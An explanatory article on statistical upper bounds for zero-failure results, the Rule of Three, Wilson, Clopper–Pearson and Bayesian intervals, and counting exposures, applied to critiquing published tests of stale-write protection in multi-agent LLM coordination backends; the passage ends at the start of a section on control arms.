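# Reporting zero observed failures when comparing coordination mechanisms for AI agents: the Rule of Three, paired seeds and agent counts

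## What it means to observe no failures

A zero-event result comes from a test in which the failure under study never occurred. Tests of multi-agent AI systems, in which several language models act at the same time on shared files or records, often produce such results because many of the failures that worry their designers are rare. Khan (2026) reports in *S-Bus* that groups of 4 to 64 agents sent 200,880 writes to three storage systems, and none of the systems accepted a write from an agent that had relied on out-of-date data.

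A failure rate of 0% correctly describes the writes that were tested, but it is only an estimate for the next write, because rare failures may not appear in a sample. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. The probability that one attempt succeeds is 0.999, so the probability that 1,000 attempts all succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. More than a third of the people who tested this system 1,000 times would see no failures and could truthfully report a rate of 0%.

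Observing no failures in a larger sample makes smaller failure rates implausible, but it can't show that the rate is zero. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would produce about 200 failures in 200,880 attempts, so observing none all but rules out that rate. However, a system that fails once in a million attempts would show no failures in 82% of tests of that size, and a deployment that makes a million writes a day should expect about one failure a day at that rate.

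Medical researchers faced this problem long before computer scientists did. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to unmonitored ward beds and has no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients cannot show that it is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made the same point to surgeons about published complication rates of zero.

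### Trials, rates and the meaning of 95%

A *trial* is one occasion on which the failure could happen and someone would record it, such as a patient, an operation or a write. An *event* is an occurrence of the failure. The *rate* is the probability that a trial produces an event. We can't observe the rate directly, so we count the events in n trials and infer which rates could plausibly have produced that count.

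The tester can work back to the true rate using a 95% *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the data by a fixed rule. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. For zero failures in n independent trials, the bound is close to 3/n, so 1,000 attempts without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%. In the example above, the true rate was 0.1%, so the bound was correct even though the observed rate of 0% was misleading. If the true rate were 0.4%, 1,000 attempts without a failure would give a bound that is too low, but that would happen only about 1.8% of the time.

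The 95% confidence level describes how often the rule gives a correct bound over many uses. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate lies below the bound, which would require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, nor is it the share of future runs that will go well. It also accounts only for chance. The computed bound can be far too low if the failure could not have happened in most of the trials, if the instruments would have missed it, or if one hidden cause determined the outcome of hundreds of trials at once. Raising the confidence level to 99% does not fix these problems.

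The bound distinguishes between zero-failure results based on different numbers of trials. A different preprint, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), reports no failures in 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew its plan, with an interval of 0 to 2.5%. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 0.0015% for zero failures in 200,880 attempts. Both observed failure rates are 0%, but the upper bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,600.

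### Agents that share data

An *agent* here is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as editing a file or changing a server's settings. When several agents work on the same material, the *coordination mechanism* is the rule that decides which agent may change what, and when. *CoAgent* (2026), another paper on the problem, sorts current practice into a few kinds. Some systems run one agent at a time, which gives up the speed expected from using several. Others divide the data in advance so that no two agents write to the same part, which requires knowing what each agent will write before it has made its plan. Others give each agent a private copy and merge the copies at the end, which leaves some inconsistencies.

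Database engineering offers two older mechanisms. Under locking, an agent reserves the data it uses and the others wait. Under optimistic concurrency control, agents read and work without waiting. When an agent tries to write, the software checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, the software rejects the write and the agent tries again. A tester can also run the agents with no control, so that the last write overwrites any earlier ones.

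The *backend* is the software that stores the shared data and accepts or rejects writes. A *run* is one complete execution of a task by a group of agents, and the *agent count*, N, is the number of agents working at once in a run. Each run contains many *attempts*, and each attempt is one try by one agent to write. A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence of "random" choices. A tester can therefore use one seed to give two mechanisms the same tasks and some of the same random variation, but not all of it, because language models can vary in their output even at settings meant to remove randomness.

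### An accepted stale write

Khan illustrates the failure with an example constructed around a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Four agents divide the repair. One owns the code that compiles database queries, another owns the script that migrates the database, another the test data, and the last the review notes. All four consult the schema, a shared description of the database.

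The migration agent and the test agent both read the schema at version 3, which specifies a PostgreSQL database. While they are writing, the query agent changes the schema to version 4, which specifies SQLite instead. The other two then save their files, each internally consistent but describing the wrong database. No error appears, because each agent saved a file that belonged to it. Both saves are *accepted stale writes*, meaning that the backend accepted them although the agents had relied on data that had since changed. Khan calls this "Type-I corruption".

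S-Bus, the backend that Khan built, guards against this by logging which version of each item it has sent to which agent. When the migration agent tries to save, S-Bus checks the log against the current state, finds that the agent was sent version 3 of the schema but version 4 is now current, and rejects the save. The agent then rereads the schema, rewrites the migration for SQLite and saves it. Khan introduces the schema as "read-only", but the failure depends on an agent changing it. If the shared material never changed, no write could be stale and the check would have nothing to catch.

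The failure is more pressing for language models than for ordinary database clients because, as Khan points out in the second preprint, an agent spends seconds or even minutes generating text between its read and its write, and the data can change in that time. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting the reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th. Khan says that this scenario is also invented. But the same preprint reproduces a related fault in a shipped product, a silently lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. The reproduction starts from an open issue in the project and uses the project's own regression test.

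### How the 200,880 attempts came about

The opening figure comes from a comparison that Khan calls Exp. PG-Comparison. Khan uses it to answer reviewers who asked why anyone needs S-Bus when an established database might give the same protection with a few dozen extra lines of code. The full comparison replaced a pilot with 3,240 attempts and at most 16 agents.

Khan ran the same workload on three backends. S-Bus keeps its data in memory and checks versions as described above. PostgreSQL 17 ran at its SERIALIZABLE setting, which lets transactions finish only if the result matches some order of running them one after another. Redis 7, a fast in-memory store, used its WATCH command. The client marks the items it has read, and Redis cancels the transaction if any of them changes before it completes. Small adapter programs gave PostgreSQL and Redis the same web interface as S-Bus, so the test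 program, or harness, could send identical requests to all three.

The harness used 30 synthetic tasks in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects. It ran every task three times at each of five agent counts on each backend, and reset the stored data before and after every run. The total was 3 backends × 5 agent counts × 30 tasks × 3 repeats, or 1,350 runs. Each *cell* (one backend at one agent count) has 90 runs. Each run had six steps, and the totals are consistent with every agent writing once per step, which would give N × 6 × 90 attempts in a cell with N agents.

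| Agent count (N) | Attempts per run | Attempts per cell (90 runs) | All three backends |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 24 | 2,160 | 6,480 |
| 8 | 48 | 4,320 | 12,960 |
| 16 | 96 | 8,640 | 25,920 |
| 32 | 192 | 17,280 | 51,840 |
| 64 | 384 | 34,560 | 103,680 |
| Total | | 66,960 per backend | 200,880 |

The sum matches the published total exactly, which suggests that the total includes no retries, since any rejected write that an agent sent again would have raised it. A caption in the preprint derives the 90 runs from 3 repeats, 30 tasks and 6 steps, but those multiply to 540. The 90 runs are 3 repeats of 30 tasks, and the steps multiply the attempts within each run.

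The attempts are unevenly distributed across cells, although every cell has the same number of runs. Runs with 64 agents supply just over half of all attempts, and runs with four agents supply about 3%. Someone who plans to run four agents on PostgreSQL has 2,160 relevant attempts as evidence, unless there is a reason to think that the agent count makes no difference.

The timings also suggest that the "agents" in the backend comparison were most likely scripted clients sending prepared text, although this isn't stated in the description. A six-step run with four agents on S-Bus took 0.105 seconds on average, which seems too short for a language model to have composed anything. In another experiment in the same preprint, where GPT-4o-mini did the writing, four agents working in parallel needed 5.29 seconds for eight steps. Using scripted clients is defensible in a test of storage software,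 since the backend handles a write the same way whoever composed it. But it shortens the gap between reading and writing from seconds to milliseconds, and stale writes arise during that gap. There is also no mention of random seeds in the description. The three backends received the same tasks, but nothing ties a given repeat on one backend to the same chance events on another.

Khan is the sole author of the *S-Bus* preprint and describes himself in the other paper as an independent researcher. That paper, dated June 2026, is a separate study of related failures with its own runtimes and experiments, and it does not revise *S-Bus* or update the backend comparison. Khan therefore both designed S-Bus and reported how its two competitors performed. This matters less for safety than it might, because the result is a tie, and Khan concludes that S-Bus is more convenient than a database but offers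 no extra structural protection. The numbers still need checking one at a time. The preprint gives three different totals for its clean attempts: 275,280, 809,710 and 884,110. They can be reconciled, since each adds up a different set of experiments, but a reader needs to check which experiments a total covers before quoting it.

The result "0 accepted stale writes in 200,880 attempts" leaves four questions open. The first is how high the true failure rate could be and still produce no failures in that many attempts. The second is what the harness counted, and whether those attempts could have failed, given that each agent wrote to its own record and no backend ever had cause to reject a write. The third is whether the attempts were independent, since as many as 384 of them came from a single run on a machine with two virtual processors. The fourth is what the zero is being compared with.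 Three equally safe backends would all show zero failures, but so would three quite different backends if the test were too easy to tell them apart.

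## The Rule of Three and other bounds for a zero count

The highest failure rate that remains plausible after a test without failures follows from one short equation. Let p be the probability that a trial fails and n the number of trials. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

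(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, the 30th root of 0.05 is about 0.905, so the bound is 9.5%. A system that failed in 9.5% of trials would pass 30 in a row one time in twenty, and a less reliable system would do so less often.

The 95% guarantee holds because a tester who reports this bound after seeing zero failures is wrong only if the true rate is above it. At any such rate, the probability of zero failures is below 5%, so the tester would make this error in fewer than 5% of repetitions. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, presents the same calculation as a hypothesis test. To test whether the rate is at least some limit ε, the tester computes (1 − ε)^n and rejects the hypothesis if the result is below 5%. The upper bound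 is the value of ε above which the test rejects. Chang also identifies the formula as the zero-count case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

The Rule of Three is a shortcut for estimating the exact bound by hand. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n. Both approximations raise the result, because −ln(1 − p) is larger than p and 3 is larger than 2.996, so the shortcut never understates the exact bound.

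If each trial fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n trials is np. The 3 in the rule is this expected number. If failures are rare and independent and three are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or 4.98%. A test with no failures therefore makes any rate that would produce three or more failures on average implausible.

| Trials (n) | Exact bound | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact bound |
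|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 15.9% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 200,880 | 0.001491% | 0.001493% | 0.1% |

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 trials, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* sets the minimum at 30. With fewer trials the rule is less accurate, but only in that its bound is too high. At n = 3 it gives 100%, which rules nothing out, while the exact bound is 63%.

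In a letter printed in Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) as a better shortcut for small samples. It stays within about 1% of the exact value from n = 3 upwards. From n = 4 to about n = 136 it is slightly too low, so it loses 3/n's guarantee of never falling below the exact value. Replacing 1.7 with 1.5 restores that guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy. Browne's letter also misprinted the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and the reply corrected 0.95 to 0.05. For 30 trials, the misprinted formula would give 0.17%, which is more than fifty times too low.

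Other confidence levels need only a different numerator. If α is the chance of error that the tester accepts, the exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n) and the approximation is −ln(α)/n. The numerator is 2.30 for 90% confidence, 4.61 for 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99% raises the bound by about half, from about 0.0015% to 0.0023% for the 200,880 writes in the backend comparison.

### From surgery to statistics journals and back

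The shortcut got its name, the Rule of Three, almost fifty years after the exact bound appeared. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also cites a 1981 note by T. A. Louis in *The American Statistician* about binomial data with no successes. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote for doctors, and their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline with no fatal accidents.

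Eypasch and colleagues revived the rule in 1995 because surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new laparoscopic (keyhole) operations. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%. One of the published reports had called laparoscopic appendectomy the method of choice, a claim that Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible if it was based on single studies.

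Jovanovic and Levy (1997) derived Bayesian versions of the rule, which appear below. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) noted that after no events among n patients, three events among another n remain quite possible. If the true rate is 3/n, the next n trials will contain at least three failures about 58% of the time. A rate of 3/n is the pessimistic end of the range, but a tester who sees three failures in a second batch has no reason to conclude that the system got worse.

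### Trials with unequal failure rates

The derivation uses the same failure rate for every trial, which is rarely realistic for agents. Some tasks cause more conflicts than others, and a run with 64 agents may behave differently from a run with four. The bound still holds if the trials are independent and the tester reads it as a bound on the average failure rate.

Take two trials with failure rates m + d and m − d, so that their average is m. The probability that both pass is

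(1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = (1 − m)^2 − d^2

If both trials had the average rate, the probability would be (1 − m)^2, which is larger by d^2. A clean record is therefore less likely when the rates differ than when they are equal. Now take a batch of n trials and move a high rate and a low rate towards each other, keeping their sum fixed, until one of them reaches the batch average. Each such move raises the probability of a clean record, and at most n − 1 moves make all the rates equal. Writing p̄ for the average rate, this gives

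(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n

If p̄ lies above the exact bound, the right-hand side is below 5%, so the left-hand side is too. The bound on the average therefore holds with at least 95% confidence. For example, 100 trials that each fail 1% of the time have a 36.6% chance of producing no failures. If 50 of them cannot fail and the other 50 fail 2% of the time, the average is still 1% and the chance is 36.4%. At the extreme, if one trial is certain to fail and the other 99 cannot, the average is still 1% but the chance is zero.

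The average weights each kind of trial by how often the tester ran it. Half of the writes in Khan's backend comparison came from runs with 64 agents, so the bound of 0.0015% applies to that mixture, and a deployment with a different mixture has a different average. The proof also multiplies the trials' probabilities, which isn't valid when trials share a hidden cause, and adjusting for unequal rates doesn't fix this.

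### Two limits for thirty leader failovers

In a test of 200,880 writes, every reasonable formula gives a bound so small that few readers would care which one the tester used. Khan's Exp. DR-9 had only 30 trials, so the choice of formula visibly changes the bound.

The experiment used a version of S-Bus that runs on three servers. The servers use Raft, a protocol in which they elect a leader and copy its log. Originally, only one server held S-Bus's record of the versions sent to each agent. If that server had crashed, the server that replaced it could not have told that a write was stale. Khan's fix copies each entry to the other servers in the background. This takes about 5 milliseconds, and the agent receives its data without waiting for it to finish.

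In each trial, one agent read an item from the leader, and the harness then killed the leader. The remaining servers elected a new one, which took a median of about two seconds. A second agent changed the item, and the first agent then tried to write based on the old version. The new leader correctly rejected the write in all 30 trials. The harness killed each of the three servers at least seven times. It always did so after the copying had time to finish, so the result doesn't cover a crash within those 5 milliseconds, a gap that Khan acknowledges.

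Khan gives two intervals for this result. The Wilson interval puts the success rate between 88.6% and 100%, which allows a failure rate of up to 11.4%. The Rule of Three allows up to 10%. Khan presents the experiment as a feasibility check and doesn't claim a tight bound, which is fair, but readers may wonder why two limits labelled "95%" differ.

Most of the difference comes from how the two methods divide the 5% chance of error. The Rule of Three is one-sided, so it assigns the full 5% to the risk that the true rate lies above the bound. A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, and it assigns 2.5% to each end. With zero failures, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot lie below it, so the 2.5% assigned to that end goes unused. GraphPad explains in *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* that the "95%" interval from its statistics program Prism therefore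 gives 97.5% confidence when the count is zero.

Clopper and Pearson devised the exact two-sided interval. Its upper limit at zero failures solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). In large samples this approaches 3.69/n, because −ln 0.025 is 3.69. R-bloggers' *Example 10.8*, which has 3.69 in its title, charts the limit for sample sizes from 10 to 10,000. For Exp. DR-9 the exact limits are 9.5% one-sided and 11.6% two-sided. Khan's two figures are closer together because the Rule of Three gives 10% rather than 9.5%, and Wilson's approximation gives slightly less than 11.6%.

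Khan adds that at least 300 trials would raise the lower limit on the success rate to 99% or more. This is correct for the Rule of Three, since 3/300 is 1%, but not for the Wilson interval that Khan prints in the same paragraph. The Wilson lower limit would be only 98.7% after 300 trials without a failure, and it would take 381 such trials to raise it to 99%.

A tester must choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the data. Planning a 95% two-sided interval but switching to the one-sided upper bound, which is lower, when no failures occur can raise the error rate above 5%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, treated such cases specially from 2004, but its maintainer restored the old algorithm in 2007 because the result no longer had 95% coverage for every true rate. For a large sample with a true rate just above 3/n, the tester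 sees no failures about 5% of the time and reports a bound that is too low. Another 1.2% of the time, eight or more failures occur and the whole two-sided interval lies above the true rate. The method therefore misses the true rate 6.2% of the time. Always reporting a one-sided upper bound, whatever the count, avoids this problem.

### Why the textbook interval collapses, and how Wilson repairs it

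Most introductory courses teach a different interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) describe as having nearly universal acceptance in practice. It takes the observed proportion p̂ and adds and subtracts a margin:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, however many trials were run. This happens because the formula estimates the variability of the data from the observed proportion, and there is no variability in a record without failures.

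The bootstrap fails for the same reason. In its usual form, it draws n outcomes with replacement from the n observed, calculates the failure rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these rates gives the interval. But if all 30 observed outcomes are passes, every resample also consists of 30 passes, so the interval is again [0, 0], no matter how many resamples are drawn. Automated evaluation pipelines often apply the bootstrap to every metric, so they will report a zero failure rate with no uncertainty.

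Wilson's method avoids the collapse by measuring variability at the rate under examination. It keeps every rate p for which the observed proportion lies within z standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p̂ equal to zero, this condition becomes

p² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the upper limit z²/(n + z²). For z = 1.96, z² is 3.84, so with 30 trials the limit is 3.84/33.84, or 11.4%, the figure Khan reports.

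Wilson's formula still uses the bell curve to convert a number of standard errors into a probability, but the distribution of a rare-failure count is not bell-shaped. The resulting error is harmless in the two-sided version. In large samples, the two-sided limit is close to 3.84/n, slightly more conservative than the exact 3.69/n. It falls slightly below the exact limit only when n is less than about 50.

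A one-sided 95% Wilson bound is too low when no failures are observed. It uses z = 1.645, whose square is 2.71, so the bound in large samples is about 2.7/n. If the expected number of failures is 2.71, a tester will see none with probability e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. With 30 trials the bound is 8.3%, and a system with that failure rate would pass all 30 trials 7.5% of the time. Someone who reads that Wilson is a good interval and sets the software to "one-sided" after a test with no failures will therefore report a lower maximum failure rate than the evidence supports.

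### Bounds that start from a prior

A tester can state the probability that the failure rate lies below some value only by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data at each rate, here (1 − p)^n, and normalizes the product to give the posterior distribution. The posterior's 95th percentile is a Bayesian upper bound, meaning that the true rate lies below it with 95% probability, given the prior.

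Statisticians usually take the prior from the beta family, written Beta(a, b), with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After n trials without a failure, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). As Winkler and colleagues explain, the prior carries about as much information as an earlier sample of a + b trials, of which a failed.

Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which Jovanovic and Levy approximated as 3/(n + 1). The prior has the same effect as one extra trial with no failure. For Exp. DR-9 the bound is 9.2%, slightly below the exact bound of 9.5%.

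The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for assuming as little as possible. Its density is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 100%. After zero failures in a large sample, twice the expected number of failures follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84, so the bound is about 1.92/n. For Exp. DR-9 the exact percentile is 6.2%, a third lower than under the uniform prior, because the clean record eliminates the peak near 100% but leaves the one near zero. A true rate just above 6.2% would produce 30 clean trials about 15% of the time, so the Jeffreys value is not a 95% confidence bound in the sense used so far.

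Given this disagreement, Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior based on what the tester actually knows. The choice among such "noninformative" priors barely matters when the data contain many failures, but with none it can move the bound almost anywhere below the uniform-prior value, because the bound from a Beta(a, a) prior approaches zero as a shrinks. Winkler and colleagues also find these priors implausible, since each assigns a 50% probability to a failure rate above one half, which nobody believes about a medical procedure that has reached patients.

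Winkler and colleagues use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make tissue visible. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. They then suppose that experts expect the new agent to resemble the old one and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. The corresponding prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%.

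That is a large gain from 167 patients, and it comes mostly from the prior. The same happens in the failover test. Suppose an engineer's experience with similar systems is equivalent to 100 earlier trials with one failure, which corresponds to Beta(1, 99). The 95th percentile is 3.0% before any test and 2.3% after 30 clean trials. The engineer may well be right, but a reader who sees only "0 failures in 30, upper bound 2.3%" would credit the experiment with the engineer's prior knowledge. A new coordination mechanism tested by its own designer has no comparable track record, and a sceptical reader has little reason to adopt the designer's prior.

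The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage when the failure rate feeds into a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know the probability that she had the disorder, which affects one child in 250,000. By the Rule of Three, the false-positive rate is at most 3/13,000. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of about 1.7% (Winkler and colleagues print 1.8%), whereas using the observed rate of zero gives 100%. An upper bound meant to be cautious about false alarms thus produced a reassuringly low probability of disease. Winkler and colleagues started from a prior based on expert advice and used the posterior mean of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, which gave 5.3%.

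The same reversal can occur in software. An operator who relies on an upper bound for a detector's false alarms will overestimate how many alarms are false and take each one less seriously. Using an upper bound is cautious only if a higher rate would lead to a more cautious decision.

In the other letter in Browne and Eddings, Wesley Eddings proposed support intervals, which require neither a prior nor a confidence level. A support interval contains every rate that makes the data at least 1/k times as probable as the best-fitting rate does. When no failures are observed, the best-fitting rate is zero, which gives the data probability 1, so the upper limit is 1 − k^(−1/n). Eddings gives 8 and 32 as typical values of k, which yield limits of 6.7% and 10.9% for Exp. DR-9. Setting k = 20 gives the exact one-sided 95% bound, so the formula is the same as before with a different justification,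 and the choice of k is a matter of convention. Winkler replied that people usually have to make decisions, for which they need a posterior probability, and that experimenters should commit to a prior and show how much the answer depends on it.

### A single best estimate

An upper bound gives the pessimistic end of the plausible range, but planners sometimes need a single number from the middle. Using the observed rate of zero would mean planning for no failures at all. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) when no failures have occurred and the observed rate otherwise. This formula approximates a numerical method that minimises the largest expected error. For Exp. DR-9 it gives 1.3%. The posterior means are 3.1% under the uniform prior and 1.6% under the Jeffreys prior.

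They object to using the Rule of Three for comparisons. If one treatment has produced complications and a new one has not, the doctor compares an ordinary estimate for the first with a worst case for the second, and the new treatment looks worse only because its risk was calculated differently. In their example, a hospital had two serious incidents in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiologist to check an X-ray of each tube before use, and the next 125 insertions passed without incident. The Rule of Three gives 2.4% for the new policy, six times the old rate. Their own formula gives 0.32%, which they take as evidence of an improvement.

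The complaint about mixing methods is correct, but the proposed remedy would often show an improvement where there was none. If the X-ray check had achieved nothing and the risk were still 0.4%, the hospital would have seen no incidents in 125 insertions about 61% of the time, and the formula would have given a lower risk each time. The other example compares 50 patients without a preventable death from sepsis with a national rate of 1%. A hospital whose rate was still 1% would also have seen no such deaths about 61% of the time. A point estimate can rank two options if someone must pick one today, but it doesn't show that they differ.

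*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also raises a stronger objection, that upper bounds become too pessimistic when a tester combines them. Suppose a system has two stages and each has passed its own 100 trials. The Rule of Three gives 3% for each stage, and adding the two gives 6%. But if the stages fail at rates a and b, the probability of seeing no failures in either set of trials is (1 − a)^100 × (1 − b)^100, which falls to 5% when a + b is about 3%. The tester should calculate a bound for the combined rate directly, since the sum of the separate bounds is about twice as high as necessary.

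### Which bound to use

The table applies all these methods to 0 failures in 30 trials. The last column gives the probability that a system whose true failure rate equals the stated value would pass all 30 trials. For a one-sided 95% confidence bound, this probability should be no more than 5%.

| Method | Approximation for large n | Value for 0 in 30 | Chance of 30 clean trials at that rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
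| Exact one-sided 95% bound | 3.00/n | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Rule of Three | 3/n | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | 3.69/n | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.84/n | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| Wilson, one-sided 95% | 2.71/n | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Uniform prior, 95th percentile | 3.00/n | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Jeffreys prior, 95th percentile | 1.92/n | 6.2% | 15% |
| Prior worth 1 failure in 100 trials, 95th percentile | 3.00/n | 2.3% | 50% |
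| Strathclyde point estimate | 0.4/n | 1.3% | 67% |
| Textbook normal interval or bootstrap | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A published claim about safety should use the exact one-sided bound, which needs no prior, has at least the stated coverage at every sample size, and is easy to compute in a spreadsheet. The Rule of Three is good enough for checking someone else's figure or making a quick estimate in a meeting, and it errs on the safe side by slightly overstating the upper bound. Both require a sample size fixed in advance. If the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they seem good enough, Chang recommends confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid at every check.

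A table where some mechanisms failed and others didn't should use two-sided intervals so that every row follows the same convention. Clopper–Pearson is the strict choice, and the two-sided Wilson interval is an acceptable approximation. Either way, the caption should name the method and state whether the limits are one-sided. Those details would have prevented confusion over Khan's 10% and 11.4%.

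For decisions that involve costs, such as whether to buy a second safeguard, the posterior distribution is more useful than any single bound because it shows how likely each level of loss is. After a test with no failures, the prior strongly influences the result, so the report should state the prior beside the result and also give the result under at least one less favourable prior. The Strathclyde estimate can be used in a budget that needs a single failure rate.

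## Which trials count: opportunity, detection and the definition of failure

Every formula for the bound divides a constant by n, so adding trials always lowers the result, even if nothing could have gone wrong in them. Suppose a tester studying how safely several agents share data adds a million writes by one agent working alone. The bound falls to about 3 in a million, but the tester has learned nothing more about sharing. The bound is informative only if n counts *exposures*, the trials in which the failure could have happened. The tester must also be able to detect the failure, and must define it to include the harm readers care about.

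### Attempts that could not have failed

A stale write is accepted only if an attempt is stale and the backend lets it through. If c is the share of attempts that are stale on arrival and q is the probability that the backend accepts a stale write, the failure rate per attempt is c × q. A test without failures puts an upper bound on this product. If c is zero, the product is zero even if the backend accepts every stale write.

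Khan's comparison of three backends was such a test. The backends rejected none of the 200,880 attempts, and the harness found no stale writes among those accepted, so by its count no attempt was stale. Software with no version check at all would have scored the same. The published bound of 1.49 × 10^-5, or 0.0015%, holds for this conflict-free workload but does not show whether any of the backends stops a conflict. Khan concedes this in a note on scope and refers readers to a different experiment for effectiveness under contention.

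Khan attributes the lack of conflicts to each agent writing only to its own record, but that can't be the whole explanation. Agents also wrote only to their own records in Workload-B, another of the paper's experiments, yet more than 90% of unprotected writes were stale. This happened because the agents read one another's records. The clients in the backend comparison probably read nothing that another client was changing.

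Counting trials without exposure to conflict can also make the bound on the failure rate too low when other trials do contain conflicts. In Exp. SCALE, groups of agents made 74,400 attempts, half on a shared record and half on separate records where no conflict could arise. Khan divides 3 by all 74,400 attempts and gets an upper bound of 0.004%. The published conflict rates on the shared record, 68% to 87% depending on the agent count, imply about 29,600 conflicts, which gives a bound of 0.010% per conflict.

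### Three denominators for one contention test

Khan designed Exp. PG-Contention to create conflicts. Agents competed for shared records on the same three backends and made 472,750 attempts. The backends rejected 427,308 of these as conflicts, about 90%, and accepted no stale write. The paper's summary table mislabels the 427,308 rejections as "commits", although a rejected write never commits. If every attempt was either accepted or rejected as a conflict, the backends accepted the other 45,442.

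The same zero therefore has three possible denominators:

| What n counts | n | Upper bound (3/n) | Question that the bound answers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Attempts | 472,750 | 0.00063% | How often does an attempt end as an accepted stale write, in a workload with this much contention? |
| Rejected conflicts | 427,308 | 0.00070% | How often does a stale write get past the check? |
| Accepted writes | 45,442 | 0.0066% | What share of the writes in the store is stale? |

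The bound per conflict, which Khan publishes as 7.0 × 10^-6, is the one that measures the mechanism and the easiest to apply elsewhere. If a team's agents conflict in 1% of attempts, and those conflicts resemble the ones in the test, the team can multiply the two figures and expect at most 7 accepted stale writes in 100 million attempts. The bound per accepted write matters to someone who relies on the stored data and never sees the rejections. It is more than nine times as high because few writes were accepted under such heavy contention.

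Khan also pools this experiment with the backend comparison and a rerun of that comparison using Rust adapters. The pooled 809,710 attempts give a bound of 0.00037%, about half the per-conflict bound. The improvement comes from 336,960 attempts on a workload designed to avoid contention, so it should not increase confidence in how the backends handle conflicts.

Even the count of rejected conflicts may overstate the exposures. A backend can reject a harmless write, and Khan says that S-Bus occasionally does so when its log holds an old entry. The conflicts may also be of the wrong kind. Before S-Bus accepts a write, it checks whether any record that the agent read, other than the one it wants to overwrite, has changed. This check would catch the migration agent in the Django example. S-Bus then checks whether the record to be overwritten has changed. If agents compete for a single record,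 only the second check can detect a conflict.

Khan does not report how many of the 427,308 rejections came from each check, but competition for shared records mainly tests the second. HTTP has offered a version of that check since 1999. The first check is what distinguishes S-Bus, and the clearest evidence for it comes from much smaller experiments.

### Switching the protection off

A tester can check whether a test creates exposures by adding a *control arm*, which repeats the test with the protection switched off. If failures appear there, they were possible in the test and the instruments can detect them.

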